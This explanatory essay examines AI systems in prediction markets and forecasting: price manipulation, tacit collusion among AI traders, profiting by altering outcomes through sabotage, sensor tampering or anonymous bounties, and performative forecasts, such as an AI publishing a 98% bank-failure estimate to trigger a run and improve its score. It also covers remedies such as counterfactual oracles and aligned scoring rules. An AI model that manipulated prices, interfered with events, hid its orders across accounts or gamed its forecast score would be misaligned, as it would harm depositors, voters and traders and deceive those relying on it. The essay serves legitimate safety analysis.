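Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on other traders suspecting manipulation. On Manifold, traders had little reason to suspect it, because each market received one small bet that left the price looking plausible. Other traders also need enough money to correct the price before the manipulator gets what it wants. If donors meet on Tuesday to decide whom to support, a return to 50 cents on Wednesday does not help them much.

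The argument is weaker still if the manipulator is also the best forecaster in the market. If an AI had a public record of beating the price, other traders would be sensible to follow its orders. Suppose it believed an event was 60% likely but kept buying until the price reached 70 cents. Other traders couldn't easily tell that it had bought past 60 cents only to move the price. The prospect of larger profits would encourage them to do more research, but this would solve the problem only if research could make them about as well informed as the AI.

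### The bets on Trump in 2024

The best-known recent case of one trader moving a price in a political betting market did not involve AI, as far as anyone has reported. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Polymarket traced a $45 million bet on Donald Trump to a French national. The bet temporarily raised Trump's odds, according to Smart and colleagues.

A price movement like this doesn't prove manipulation. The trader may have bought a lot of Trump's shares because they seemed too cheap. Trump's victory doesn't show whether they were, because a candidate with a 50% chance and one with a 65% chance both win often. It is also hard to say how much of any rise came from this trader rather than from news or other people's bets, because there was no identical market without the trader to compare with.

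The effect could have spread beyond Polymarket. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, cites a comparison of four platforms in which Polymarket's prices predicted later prices on Kalshi, but not the reverse. In the same data, the direction of large trades strongly predicted which way prices would move next. A trader who saw a large bet on Trump therefore had some reason to follow it, whatever the motive behind it. But prices differed between the platforms for long periods, so someone who checked both would often have seen different probabilities.

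None of this shows that the bet changed a vote. Smart and colleagues leave any effect of prices on voters out of their model and describe that question as unresolved. Answering it would require comparing voters who saw the higher odds with similar voters who did not, while polls, advertising and news were influencing both groups. Rasooly and Rozzi's random bets are a good starting point for such a study, but the two researchers measured only the effect on prices, not on what readers did.

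### From a price to a decision

A price can affect people's decisions even if they learn nothing about the event from it. Nechepurenko, a researcher at a private firm in Dubai, argues that a widely known price can become a focal point, something people coordinate around because each expects the others to do so. For example, ten donors might each privately doubt that candidate A can win but keep giving because they assume the other nine are committed. If A's price falls to 30 cents and they all know that the others have seen it, each may expect the rest to stop giving and so stop too, even if none of them thinks the market is accurate.

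Nechepurenko expects donors, party officials and the media to respond to prices much more than ordinary voters do. His main political example is the market on whether Joe Biden would leave the 2024 race. The price reportedly rose from about 19 cents before Biden's June debate with Trump to about 50 cents by the next day. He thinks donors and party officials came to use the price in judging Biden's chances, but they had also seen the debate. Nechepurenko accepts that the available evidence can't separate the market's contribution from everything else, and he calls the size of the effect an open question.

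He finds stronger evidence in finance. FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from futures prices, showed about a 50% chance of a June 2024 interest rate cut until a high inflation figure came out that April. The probability fell to 19.4% in a day, and traders and firms used the new number when they set prices and hedged risks. But real news moved that probability, so the example doesn't show that firms would have reacted the same way, or for as long, if one trader had moved it.

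Nechepurenko proposes an index of which price moves are likely to change behaviour. A move scores higher if it lasts, if most of the trading goes in one direction and if the money comes from many traders. After the June debate, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket jumped by 11 points, but only two remained four hours later. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price also jumped by 11 points, and it stayed there. Nechepurenko gives the first move a score of about 0.15 and the second about 0.68. These are rough estimates, partly because he lacked data on how concentrated the trading was, and he didn't test whether people's behaviour matched the scores.

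A manipulator might also score well on this index. Heavy buying by one trader makes the market look one-sided, which the index counts as consensus. The index lowers the score when a few traders hold most of the money, but an AI might avoid this by splitting its orders among many accounts. Polymarket's accounts are pseudonymous, so outsiders could have trouble connecting them.

Timing could also help a manipulator. Nechepurenko estimates that Polymarket's election market had the most public influence between June and August 2024. An order of the same size moved the price more than ten times as far in that period as close to the election. If he is right, a manipulator could have moved the price for less money when it had the most influence.

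But even if an AI could change people's behaviour, it might not be able to control the direction of the change. A high price for A could attract donors who like to back winners, or it could lead A's supporters to think they needn't vote. On the day of the Brexit referendum, betting markets gave Remain a chance of roughly 75%, and Remain lost. Complacency may have contributed, or the forecast may have been wrong. Nechepurenko points out that we can't tell from the data which explanation is right.

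He also suggests that AI systems could strengthen the effect of prices, because many of them may read the same number and react at nearly the same time. He reports that financial data services already show market probabilities and that analysts increasingly use AI tools to summarise them. He describes his strongest claims about AI as speculative. AI systems could certainly react faster than people, but whether they would give a strange price more weight depends on how their developers build them.

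A fixed rule would make the response much more predictable. Suppose a donor's software sends A's campaign $100,000 as soon as the price reaches 70 cents. An AI that knew about the rule could trigger the payment at an expected loss of $872, even if other traders corrected the price an hour later. This example is invented, but it suggests that the most dangerous combination is a thinly traded market and a reader that acts on its price automatically. A presidential election market seems a much harder target because it has many traders and its readers also follow the polls.

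Governments may also read prices, as the proposal in the US Army bulletin shows. Critics raised the problem of manipulation when the US government cancelled a planned exchange called the Policy Analysis Market in 2003. They feared that terrorists would trade there to draw attention away from their real targets. (As Rasooly and Rozzi note, the exchange would not have let anyone bet on where or when terrorists would strike.)

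People can protect themselves from manipulation by trusting prices less, but they may then make worse decisions. In *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan ran an experiment in which managers could use market prices to make decisions. The managers used the prices too little when there were manipulators in the market. Suspecting manipulation also led them to trust prices less and choose worse policies, even when there was none. An AI that people knew to be trading heavily could therefore make a market less useful to them without placing a dishonest order.

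### AI traders that learn to hold back

Several AIs trading in the same market could distort its price even if none of them tried to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a financial market in which the informed traders were reinforcement-learning programs, which try different actions and learn to favour the more profitable ones. The programs made more profit than they would have by competing, although they had no agreement and no way to communicate.

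They did this by trading cautiously. An informed trader who buys a lot pushes the price towards the truth, which leaves less profit for all the informed traders. If they all hold back, the price stays wrong for longer and they make more money in total. Each of them could normally gain by trading a little more than the others, so they will keep holding back only if something deters them from doing that.

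Dou and colleagues found that the answer depended on market conditions. When there was little random trading and many investors ignored information, the programs learned to punish aggressive trading. If the price suggested that one program had traded aggressively, the others did the same, which made the original move unprofitable. In other conditions, the programs held back because they learned badly. A program might lose money on an aggressive order through bad luck and stop trying such orders before learning that they were profitable on average. Because the programs shared this flaw, they all became too cautious.

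Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, since the word implies a secret agreement and the Wharton paper says there was none. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't change the finding that prices in the simulation were less informative. The lack of an agreement also makes the behaviour harder to detect, because an exchange that searched for messages between the programs would find none.

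The simulation differs from a prediction market in important ways. Yang (2025), in discussion slides that share the paper's title, describes the simulation as an endlessly repeated trading game. Punishment works there because there is always another round. An election contract pays out once, so the threat of punishment weakens as election day approaches. Sports contracts are more like the simulation, because the same traders can meet in similar markets every day. Even in those markets, anyone with an account could take the profits that the cautious traders passed up.

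The AI traders in public tests such as *Prediction Arena* are also different because they are language models, which can read the news and reason about a contract without first going through many rounds of trial and error in that market. Learned punishment is therefore less likely than shared mistakes to carry over to prediction markets. If many accounts run on the same model, they may all misjudge A's chances in the same way and push the price in the same direction, and an observer could easily mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

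## Would holding a bet give an AI a reason to change the outcome?

An AI that holds "yes" shares on candidate A makes more money if A wins, so it has a reason to help A win. Outcome manipulation means acting to make an event turn out the way one has bet. Whether it is profitable depends on how many shares the AI holds, how much it can change the probability of that outcome, and how much doing so costs.

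### When interference pays

Let the AI hold N "yes" shares, and suppose some action would raise the event's probability by d at a cost of c dollars. The action then adds N × d dollars to the expected payout, so it is profitable if

N × d > c

For an AI holding 100,000 "yes" shares, raising the event's probability by 20 points is worth $20,000 in expectation. If the AI cared only about money, it would raise the probability whenever doing so cost less than $20,000. What it paid for the shares doesn't affect this decision, because it can't get that money back by leaving the event alone. The cost includes expected penalties, so a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine adds $5,000. Someone who holds "no" shares has the same incentive to make the event less likely.

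The purchase price matters if the AI plans the interference before it buys. In a very deep market run by Hanson's automated market maker, with b at 1,000,000 and a starting price of 50 cents, the AI would pay $51,249 for 100,000 shares. If it could then raise the event's probability from 50% to 70%, the shares would pay $70,000 on average, for an expected profit of $18,751 before the cost of interfering. In the smaller market with b at 10,000, the same 20-point rise would give the AI an expected profit of at most $823, because its own buying would push the price to 70 cents after 8,473 shares. Even guaranteeing the outcome would earn it at most $6,931.

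A liquid market makes it expensive to manipulate the price, but it also lets a trader build a stake large enough to make manipulating the outcome worthwhile.

The incentive disappears when the AI sells its shares, and it also depends on what else the trader stands to gain or lose from the outcome. The owners of the Spanish football club stood to lose less from relegation because of their bet, but the bet would have made them want relegation only if the payout exceeded the lost revenue.

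### Why an AI might have cheap means

Most major events cost far too much to influence. Nobody can raise a presidential candidate's chances by 20 points for $20,000, so there is good reason not to worry much about an AI swinging a national election to win a bet. But a manipulator can search thousands of contracts for one whose outcome is cheap to influence, and buy shares in that.

Exchanges list many contracts on small matters. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* mentions a $686,000 market on how often Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Another market was on whether a White House press briefing would last more than 65 minutes. The press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, ended it after 64 minutes and 24 seconds, and the price of a bet on a shorter briefing jumped from 2 cents to $1. Some people accused her of trading on it. The commentator Alan Cole replied that she could have won only about $4,000,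 which is very little to risk her job for. His reply is convincing, but a reporter could have reversed the result by asking one more question.

An AI that can send messages could suggest that question to reporters. If it can publish, it could write posts that Musk is likely to answer, and if it can run code, it could inflate a download count that decides a contract. These are guesses, and many attempts would fail. But an action that costs $5 and raises the probability by two percentage points is profitable on average for anyone with more than 250 shares. Cole also observes that the markets most open to manipulation are usually small compared with the wealth of the people who decide them. An AI, though, has no salary or reputation to protect, and it could try the same thing in hundreds of small markets.

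Skill at forecasting might make it even easier for an AI to change an outcome. To forecast an event well, an AI needs to know what the event depends on, and it can use the same knowledge to find where a small action would make the most difference. The AI would know to leave a contract alone when the result was almost certain, and to act when it was close to a threshold.

A language model that has learned to trade honestly may never consider interfering with an outcome, even when doing so would be profitable. Training could change that if a developer let the AI trade in live markets, gave it email and a web browser, and reinforced whatever made money. If a message happened to change an outcome profitably, the training would reinforce the message along with any good forecasts. Training on recorded data, like the Kalshi histories that Arora and Malpani used, wouldn't teach an AI to interfere,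 because nothing it does can change a past event. For the same reason, a test on recorded data can't show whether an AI would interfere if it had the chance.

### When the traders decide the outcome

Sometimes the people who trade on an event also control it. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game*, model this as a game between two players, Alice and Bob. Each has private evidence about a question, such as whether a university instructor is any good. Alice and then Bob may trade with an automated market maker. Each then votes 0 or 1, and the contract pays the average of the votes in dollars, so it pays nothing, 50 cents or $1.

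Alice always trades and votes for profit. Bob may not turn up to trade, and in that case he votes honestly according to his evidence. If he does trade, he too votes for profit.

Suppose the market uses Hanson's logarithmic rule with b at 10,000, and Alice raises the price from 50 to 80 cents. She will now vote 1, because that can only increase the value of her shares. Bob can work this out from the price, so he knows that the contract will pay $1 if he votes 1 and 50 cents if he votes 0. He earns $2,231 either way, by moving the price from 80 cents to the payout his vote will produce.

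At any price between 50 and 80 cents, Bob earns more by agreeing with Alice. If she raised the price to 90 cents, he would earn $1,054 by agreeing and $5,108 by voting against her, so she stops at 80 cents and makes $4,700. Together they make $6,931, the most the market maker can lose, without needing to speak to each other. Bob's evidence about the instructor has no effect on his vote.

Chakraborty and Das prove that the game has two types of equilibrium, in which neither player would gain by changing strategy alone. If Bob is likely enough to trade, the players collude as above. If he will probably stay out, Alice can't rely on him to cooperate, so she moves the price to the average vote she expects. The price then reveals what she knows, although she may still vote against her own evidence to match the vote she expects from Bob.

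Collusion is hard to avoid in this game. In two of Chakraborty and Das's examples with the logarithmic rule, it stops only when the chance that Bob doesn't trade exceeds 83% in one and 96% in the other. Whenever Bob does trade, the final price matches the outcome exactly, because he knows how both of them will vote. A market's accuracy therefore doesn't show that its traders didn't influence the outcome.

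The two traders in the game completely control the outcome, which is rare. Chakraborty and Das chose this setting because people who have little effect on an event also have little incentive to manipulate it. They also sketch a version with extra voters who never trade and always vote honestly. That version still has two types of equilibrium, but prices reveal more than in the two-player game.

The model isn't about AI, but it could apply to AI systems that bet on their own work. Suppose two AI agents each write half of a piece of software and both trade on its release date. Each could infer from the price what the other intended to do, and they could settle on a delay without exchanging messages. If they ran on the same AI model, they might predict each other especially well.

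### Paying forecasters without rewarding sabotage

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, ask whether a principal, the person or organisation that wants a forecast, can pay for it without creating this incentive. They give the example of a company whose internal market on a product release might encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme principal-aligned if it gives forecasters no incentive to do things that would harm the principal.

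A simple example shows how such a scheme can work. A company pays an AI to forecast whether a product will be late. If the AI states a probability r, the company pays it

100 × (1 − (r − x)²) dollars

where x is 1 if the product is late and 0 if it is on time. This is a proper scoring rule, so honesty gives the best expected payment as long as the AI can't affect the release. But an AI that states 90% receives $99 if the product is late and $19 if it isn't, so a delay is worth $80 to it.

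Now the company adds a bonus of $100 if the product is on time. The AI that stated 90% receives $119 for an on-time release and still $99 for a late one. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so the AI still maximizes its expected payment by stating its true estimate. Whatever it forecasts, even 100%, it never receives more for a late release than for an on-time one.

The safeguard becomes expensive when there are many forecasters. A company with 50 of them can normally save money by paying only for improvements to a shared forecast, as Hanson's market maker does. But if any of the 50 could delay the product, the company has to pay each of them a bonus. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that, in the worst case, the cost of a principal-aligned scheme relative to one without the safeguard grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

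The extra cost could be modest for a company with a single AI forecaster. But the scheme works only if the company knows which outcomes it wants to prevent and the AI has no larger bet elsewhere. A $100 bonus wouldn't restrain an AI that also held 100,000 shares on a late release. Kalshi and Polymarket can't easily copy the scheme, because winnings there come from other traders, who have no reason to pay someone for leaving the event alone.

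Some bets encourage useful work. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023), which summarises the research by Shi and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who works to get software released sooner. An AI programmer holding shares that pay out if the software is released on time would have a reason to finish it, but might also have a reason to skip testing.

### A market as an anonymous bounty

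In the mid-1990s, Jim Bell proposed using predictions to pay for murder. In his essay *Assassination Politics*, he imagined an organisation with a list of people, mostly government officials, whom it accused of violating others' rights. It would offer a cash prize to anyone who correctly "predicted" the date on which someone on the list would die, which the killer would be in the best position to do. Guessers would have to enclose some untraceable digital cash, to discourage random guesses, and encryption would hide their identities. The organisation could claim that it was paying only for a prediction.

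A similar fear contributed to the outcry that ended the Policy Analysis Market in 2003. According to the online essay *What are prediction markets?*, critics thought people could profit from harmful events they had helped cause.

An ordinary contract can also work as a bounty, without a list or an organiser. Suppose a sponsor wants a rival's product launch to fail, and the market gives failure a 5% chance. The sponsor buys 100,000 "no" shares on failure at 95 cents each. Whoever takes the other side pays $5,000 for 100,000 "yes" shares and gains $95,000 if the launch fails. The sponsor has bet against the event they want, so their loss would pay a saboteur who holds the "yes" shares. If the launch succeeds, the sponsor makes $5,000. Neither side needs to know who the other is, and to anyone else the sponsor looks like a trader who is confident that the launch will go well.

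This is a wasteful way to hire a saboteur, because people who do nothing can also buy the cheap "yes" shares, and the sponsor must pay them too if the launch fails. Someone able to sabotage the launch may never notice the offer, or may not realise that it is more than an ordinary bet. The method therefore seems most useful to a sponsor who cares more about staying anonymous than about saving money.

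An AI could sponsor such a bet to pay people for physical work it couldn't do itself, even if its designers had stopped it from sending messages or hiring anyone. It could also be the buyer, responding to a bounty someone else had set up. If a widely used AI trader reliably chased profits, a malicious person could offer it cheap shares in an event they wanted it to cause. The developer would then have to worry about the motives of everyone who traded with the AI, as well as the AI's own goals.

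Contracts on disasters are especially troubling because causing a disaster is often easier than preventing one. Paddison (2026), in *People are making wildfire bets on prediction markets*, reports that some markets take bets on wildfires and that experts fear this could lead to disaster. One person can start a fire with a match, but preventing every fire in a region takes many people. So even if both sides have equal sums at stake, traders who bet on a fire can influence the outcome much more easily.

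### What people have already done

The reports described below involve people, some of whom are only suspected of altering an outcome, and the evidence against them varies a lot in strength. None of the reports attributes an altered outcome to an AI.

*What are prediction markets?* describes a basketball player who changed how he played to win a bet. Jontay Porter and his associates bet that he would take fewer than 4.5 rebounds in a game for the Toronto Raptors. He took three, said he was injured and left. The betting site noticed the unusually heavy bets and warned the league, which later revealed the scheme. A prediction market contract on his rebounds would have created the same incentive.

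In another case, the person who changed the outcome doesn't seem to have wanted the money. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, ended an earnings call by saying he had been following a market on which words the company would use, then recited five of them, including "Bitcoin" and "Staking". Astral Codex Ten points out that Armstrong is worth about $10 billion and the market was worth about $50,000. He later described his remarks as trolling. The episode shows how easily one person can settle some contracts, but it is not evidence that Armstrong had placed a bet.

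People can also tamper with a contract's resolution instead of the event, by altering the data that the exchange relies on or influencing whoever makes the ruling. The profit condition is the same, except that d is now the change in the probability that the contract pays. This can cost much less than changing the event. For example, a trader may be able to raise a Paris temperature reading by four degrees for an evening by warming the thermometer.

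French police are investigating whether someone changed an outcome that they had bet on. In April 2026, Polymarket settled its contracts on the daily high temperature in Paris using readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets* describes sudden evening jumps in those readings on 6 and 15 April. On the second evening, the reading rose from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. Traders had bet about $1.4 million in total on the two days' contracts, and the volume for each day was more than double the usual amount. According to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026), no neighbouring station recorded a similar change.

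One trader bet $119 on 15 April that the day's high would not be 18°C and won $21,398, according to Gazzetta's *Γαλλία*. Another bet had won about $14,000 on 6 April. France's weather service filed a complaint about tampering, and members of a weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer on the sensor. But nobody had confirmed the cause, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). The winning bets are suspicious, but they don't prove that anyone tampered with the sensor.

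Polymarket switched to a station at Le Bourget airport on 19 April, but the new contracts still relied on a single station. Ta Nea reports that Polymarket did not reverse the payouts. In July, France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block Polymarket, according to *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity* (Mamudi, 2026).

A similar Polymarket contract asked whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and its rules relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War, a research organisation. A few hours before the resolution, the institute's map changed to falsely show the town under Russian control. Polymarket ruled that "yes" had won, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the change unapproved and dismissed a member of staff. Astral Codex Ten presumes that this person was involved and guesses that the winnings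 were in the mid six figures, but nobody has established who made the money.

News reports can also decide how a contract pays out, which gives traders a reason to put pressure on journalists. The Straits Times reports that an Israeli journalist says Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. It doesn't say whether any of those users made money.

Traders have also tried to influence the ruling itself. In UMA's votes on disputed Polymarket contracts, the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners, so each voter wants to vote with the majority. Astral Codex Ten describes a dispute over whether Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States. People holding "yes" shares campaigned for a ruling in their favour while Polymarket's staff were away. With two minutes left, an employee announced that Polymarket's view was "no". That was too late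 for voters to switch, so the company changed its recommendation, and "yes" won with 99% of the vote. The essay calls this the only real breakdown among the disputes it reviews.

Other disputes came from unclear wording, which can cause disagreement even when nobody cheats. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, and then couldn't agree whether one of his jackets counted. Unclear wording also helps manipulators, because a few persuasive arguments might be enough to change a close ruling, and language models can write arguments very cheaply.

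Astral Codex Ten includes such stories reluctantly, because Polymarket resolves about 1,000 markets a month and Kalshi almost 5,000, so a few will go wrong and losing traders will make some false accusations. These cases don't show that manipulation is common. However, the rate of manipulation among human traders may be a poor guide to the rate among AI traders. The human rate depends on how many people have the means, time and nerve to interfere, and an AI might find it much easier to look for opportunities and act on them.

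### Fraud law and the stock market

Manipulating an outcome can already be illegal. Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) warns that people who try to influence the event behind a contract on a regulated US exchange could face discipline, liability or a criminal conviction. In France, tampering with an automated data system carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000. Even without the threat of prison, the $21,398 win would not have been worth the risk if the chance of having to pay that fine was more than about 7%.

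Such penalties may deter an AI's operator, who has money and freedom to lose. They deter the AI itself only if its training or instructions lead it to avoid breaking the law, or if it tries to avoid losses to its operator. An operator who doesn't know what the AI is doing can't be deterred from it. Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the crime. Unusually large bets exposed Porter, and an AI could avoid that mistake by spreading small bets across many markets.

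Defenders of prediction markets often reply that stock markets create similar incentives but rarely lead to sabotage, such as a trader betting that a company's shares will fall and then damaging its factory. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but it also means that an AI with a brokerage account would have a reason to interfere with companies, even if its designers had banned it from prediction markets.

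A small bet on a single event can earn far more in a prediction market than in the stock market. Suppose a product delay would reduce a company's share price by 2%. Someone who bets $10,000 against the shares makes about $200 from the delay. If a prediction market contract that pays $1 in the event of a delay costs 20 cents, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 contracts and makes a profit of $40,000. This assumes there are enough sellers at that price, and stock options could narrow the gap. The stock market is still more tempting for someone with millions of dollars, because it can absorb much larger bets.

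The two kinds of market also have different social benefits to weigh against these incentives. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue that securities markets finance businesses and help households save for retirement, while the main social benefit of prediction markets is the information in their prices. Outcome manipulation can undermine that benefit even when the prices are accurate. If a trader buys shares that pay out if a factory burns down, and then starts the fire, the rising price correctly predicted the fire, but the town would have been safer without the market.

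## Would an AI that only publishes forecasts be free of influence?

The main objection to relying on a trading ban is that an AI barred from trading can still publish probabilities, and people who trust a forecast often act on it. If donors believe an AI that gives candidate A a 30% chance of winning, they may stop donating to A and so make A's defeat more likely, even though the AI has no money or shares in the market.

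A performative prediction is one that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Perdomo and co-authors founded the field of performative prediction in 2020, though the overview *Performative Prediction* (2023) starts from 1950s results by Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a route that clogs because so many drivers take it after an app predicts it will be fastest. The property site Zillow's price predictions may be another example, since according to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) they directly affect what houses sell for.

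Drivers stuck in traffic will notice that the app was wrong. It is much harder to notice a forecast that makes itself right.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's estimate of the chance that a bank will fail this month. If the estimate is below 50%, most depositors keep their money in the bank, and it fails with probability 10%. If the estimate is 50% or more, depositors rush to withdraw, and the bank fails with probability 98%. The AI receives a logarithmic score for its forecast, and scores closer to zero are better.

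| Published forecast | Chance of failure after publication | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | −0.33 |
| 30% | 10% | −0.44 |
| 60% | 98% | −0.52 |
| 98% | 98% | −0.10 |

Only two forecasts, 10% and 98%, match the risk that results from publishing them. Researchers call forecasts like these self-consistent, or fixed points. Both would be honest, but 98% has the better expected score, so an AI that chose forecasts to get the best expected score would publish 98% and cause the run.

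A failure that is 98% likely is easier to predict than one that is 10% likely, so the AI scores better by raising the risk, even if it has nothing against banks. If it could calm depositors enough to lower the risk to 1%, it would do that instead, because its expected score would be higher still, at −0.06.

Checking the AI's record would not reveal the problem. If it published 98% for a hundred such banks, about 98 would fail, and its forecasts would look excellent. But if it had published 10% instead, about 88 of the failed banks would have survived.

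The numbers are invented, and real depositors don't all panic at the same threshold. The AI wouldn't need a trading account to have this influence, but it would have to understand its influence and choose forecasts with that in mind, which a system that learned only from past questions might never do.

### Predict-O-Matic and its real-life relatives

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, by Demski, is a short story about a forecasting system that its makers built for accuracy and that ends up interfering with the world. When it predicts that stocks will rise, they rise, and many people vote according to its predictions. A character also worries that the system will steer the world towards whatever is easiest to predict, which could be a bleak and regimented society. Another worry in the story is that training might produce a part of the system that thinks strategically. Training would keep that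 part because it usually improves the forecasts, so it could distort a few of them for its own purposes and still be kept.

A story can't show that any of this happens, so *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* collects actual cases, though it warns that some are speculative. None of them involves an AI forecaster. In one case, a forecast from the summer of 2014 put the number of Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if nobody did more to stop the disease. The true number was far lower. People later credited the forecast with helping to trigger the international response. If they were right, the forecast was useful partly because it helped prevent the outcome it described.

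The collection also suggests that overconfident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory in 2016 kept some of her voters at home. This is plausible but hard to establish, for the same reasons that the effect of betting odds on voters is hard to measure. There is better evidence about one official, James Comey, who was then director of the FBI. Days before the election, he told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that his assumption that she would win had influenced his decision.

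An older paper quoted in the collection works out what an honest pollster should do when voters react to polls. If the pollster adjusts the published figure for the expected reaction, there is always at least one figure that will come true without changing the winner. But other figures may also come true if published, and lead to a win for the candidate who would otherwise have lost. The pollster is then in the same position as the AI with two honest forecasts for the bank.

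There is less evidence that forecasters act to make the world more predictable. The closest case in the collection is the spread of fixed surnames, which states promoted because they made people easier to count, tax and conscript. But the officials did this to raise revenue and armies, and they were not scored on forecasts.

### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Most work on scoring rules has assumed that the forecaster can't influence the event. McCarthy listed this among his assumptions as early as 1956, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues dropped the assumption and found that a proper scoring rule might not reward a self-consistent forecast.

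To see why, take another bank, whose depositors respond gradually. Every point on the published forecast adds a quarter of a point to the risk:

true risk = 15% + forecast / 4

The only self-consistent forecast is 20%. Suppose we score the AI with the proper rule from the late-product example, where the penalty is the squared error, (r − x)². If the AI publishes 20%, its expected penalty is 0.160. If it publishes 5%, the risk falls to about 16% and the expected penalty falls to its minimum, 0.149. So the AI publishes 5% while believing that the risk is more than three times as high.

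A lower forecast calms depositors and makes the bank's survival more predictable, and the AI gains more from that predictability than it loses in accuracy. Under this rule, and with a steady response like this one, the gap between the stated and true probabilities equals the strength of the response times the forecast's distance from 50%, which here is 0.25 × 45 points, or about 11 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, meaning one that makes honesty the only best answer when forecasts have no influence, there is some situation like this in which the best-scoring forecast is not self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. The bank with a 50% threshold is an exception, because small changes to a forecast of 10% or 98% don't affect its depositors. In 948 simulated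 cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by an average distance of 0.10, which is about the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another.

For yes/no questions, a designer who knows how strongly the world can respond to a forecast can choose a scoring rule that keeps the gap as small as they like, but such a rule penalizes some errors far more than others. Suppose raising the forecast by one percentage point can move the risk by half a point, and the designer accepts a gap of 0.7 points. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues use then penalizes a small error near 67% about 360 times as much as the same error near 50%, so an AI trained on it might forecast badly near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the gap as small as the designer likes.

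Even the yes/no solution fails for the bank with two self-consistent forecasts, because the rule still favours either the higher or the lower one. A designer could choose a rule that favours low forecasts, but that would backfire on questions where people want the event to happen, such as whether a vaccination campaign will succeed.

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation. He constructed a simple class of rules that avoids this in his model, which includes audits. The other remedies rely less on the scoring rule and instead change what the AI forecasts or how its developers train it.

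### Forecasting as if nobody will read the answer

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering AI that chooses each answer as if nobody would read it. To train one, operators hide a small random share of its answers until the outcome is known, and score only those.

Suppose the newspaper hides one forecast in 20, and the bank with the 50% threshold fails with probability 10% when no forecast appears. The AI is scored only on the hidden forecasts, so a forecast of 98% has an expected score of −3.52, against −0.33 for 10%, and the AI has no reason to cause a run. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with a diagram of causes and effects. What happens in the actual world no longer affects the AI's reward, so the AI has no incentive to influence it.

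The forecast describes what would happen if nobody read it, which can be a strength or a weakness. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want warnings that keep the predicted harm from happening. A health ministry would want to know how many people will catch Ebola if nobody acts on the forecast. But it doesn't much help a driver to know which route would be fastest if no drivers saw the app's forecast.

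The training can also go wrong, as Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, who both contributed to the work on scoring rules, discuss in a post on the AI Alignment Forum. People usually want an answer to the question they asked, so if the newspaper hides a forecast, an editor may ask the same question in different words. Depositors will see the second answer and may run, and the operators will then score the hidden forecast against a result that the AI influenced.

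A second AI creates a similar problem. Suppose two newspapers each publish forecasts from their own counterfactual oracle. When one paper hides its forecast, depositors can still read the other's. If the published forecast is 98%, they withdraw their money, and the hidden forecast scores best if it is also 98%. Each AI could therefore correctly predict the effect of the other's forecast, and together they could keep causing runs. To rule this out, the AIs would have to forecast a world in which no oracle exists or could exist, and Rubi and Johannes say nobody currently knows how to train them to do that.

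Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, limits how much information an answer can carry. This should make it harder to talk users into something, since a long message leaves far more room for persuasion than a number. The limit would not help the bank, whose fate depends only on whether the forecast is above or below 50%.

### Ignoring the effects of the answer

Rubi and Johannes call an oracle consequence-blind if it ignores the effects of a prediction when choosing it. A consequence-blind AI would not publish 98% to make the bank's failure more predictable, because it would treat the bank's fate as fixed. They consider consequence-blindness ideal for safety but don't know how to train for it. In a training set of past questions, the AI's own forecast never changed the result, so an AI that considers its influence and one that ignores it could give the same answers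 throughout training and differ only once people started reading their forecasts.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, describes one way such blindness could arise. The AI might have a model of the world that includes something called the Predict-O-Matic, which seems to make accurate predictions, without recognizing that the Predict-O-Matic is itself.

Restricting the AI to publishing forecasts would remove its motive for causing a run, but its forecasts might still cause one. To forecast whether the bank will fail, the AI has to assume what forecast depositors will read. If it expects them to read a forecast of 98%, it will predict a run and publish 98%. Rubi and Johannes suggest having the AI assume that a much simpler forecaster makes the published predictions. For example, if it assumed that the newspaper always printed the historical failure rate for banks,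 it would expect no panic and publish 10%. Someone would still have to choose the simple forecaster, and the AI's forecast could be wrong if people responded to it differently than they would to the simple one.

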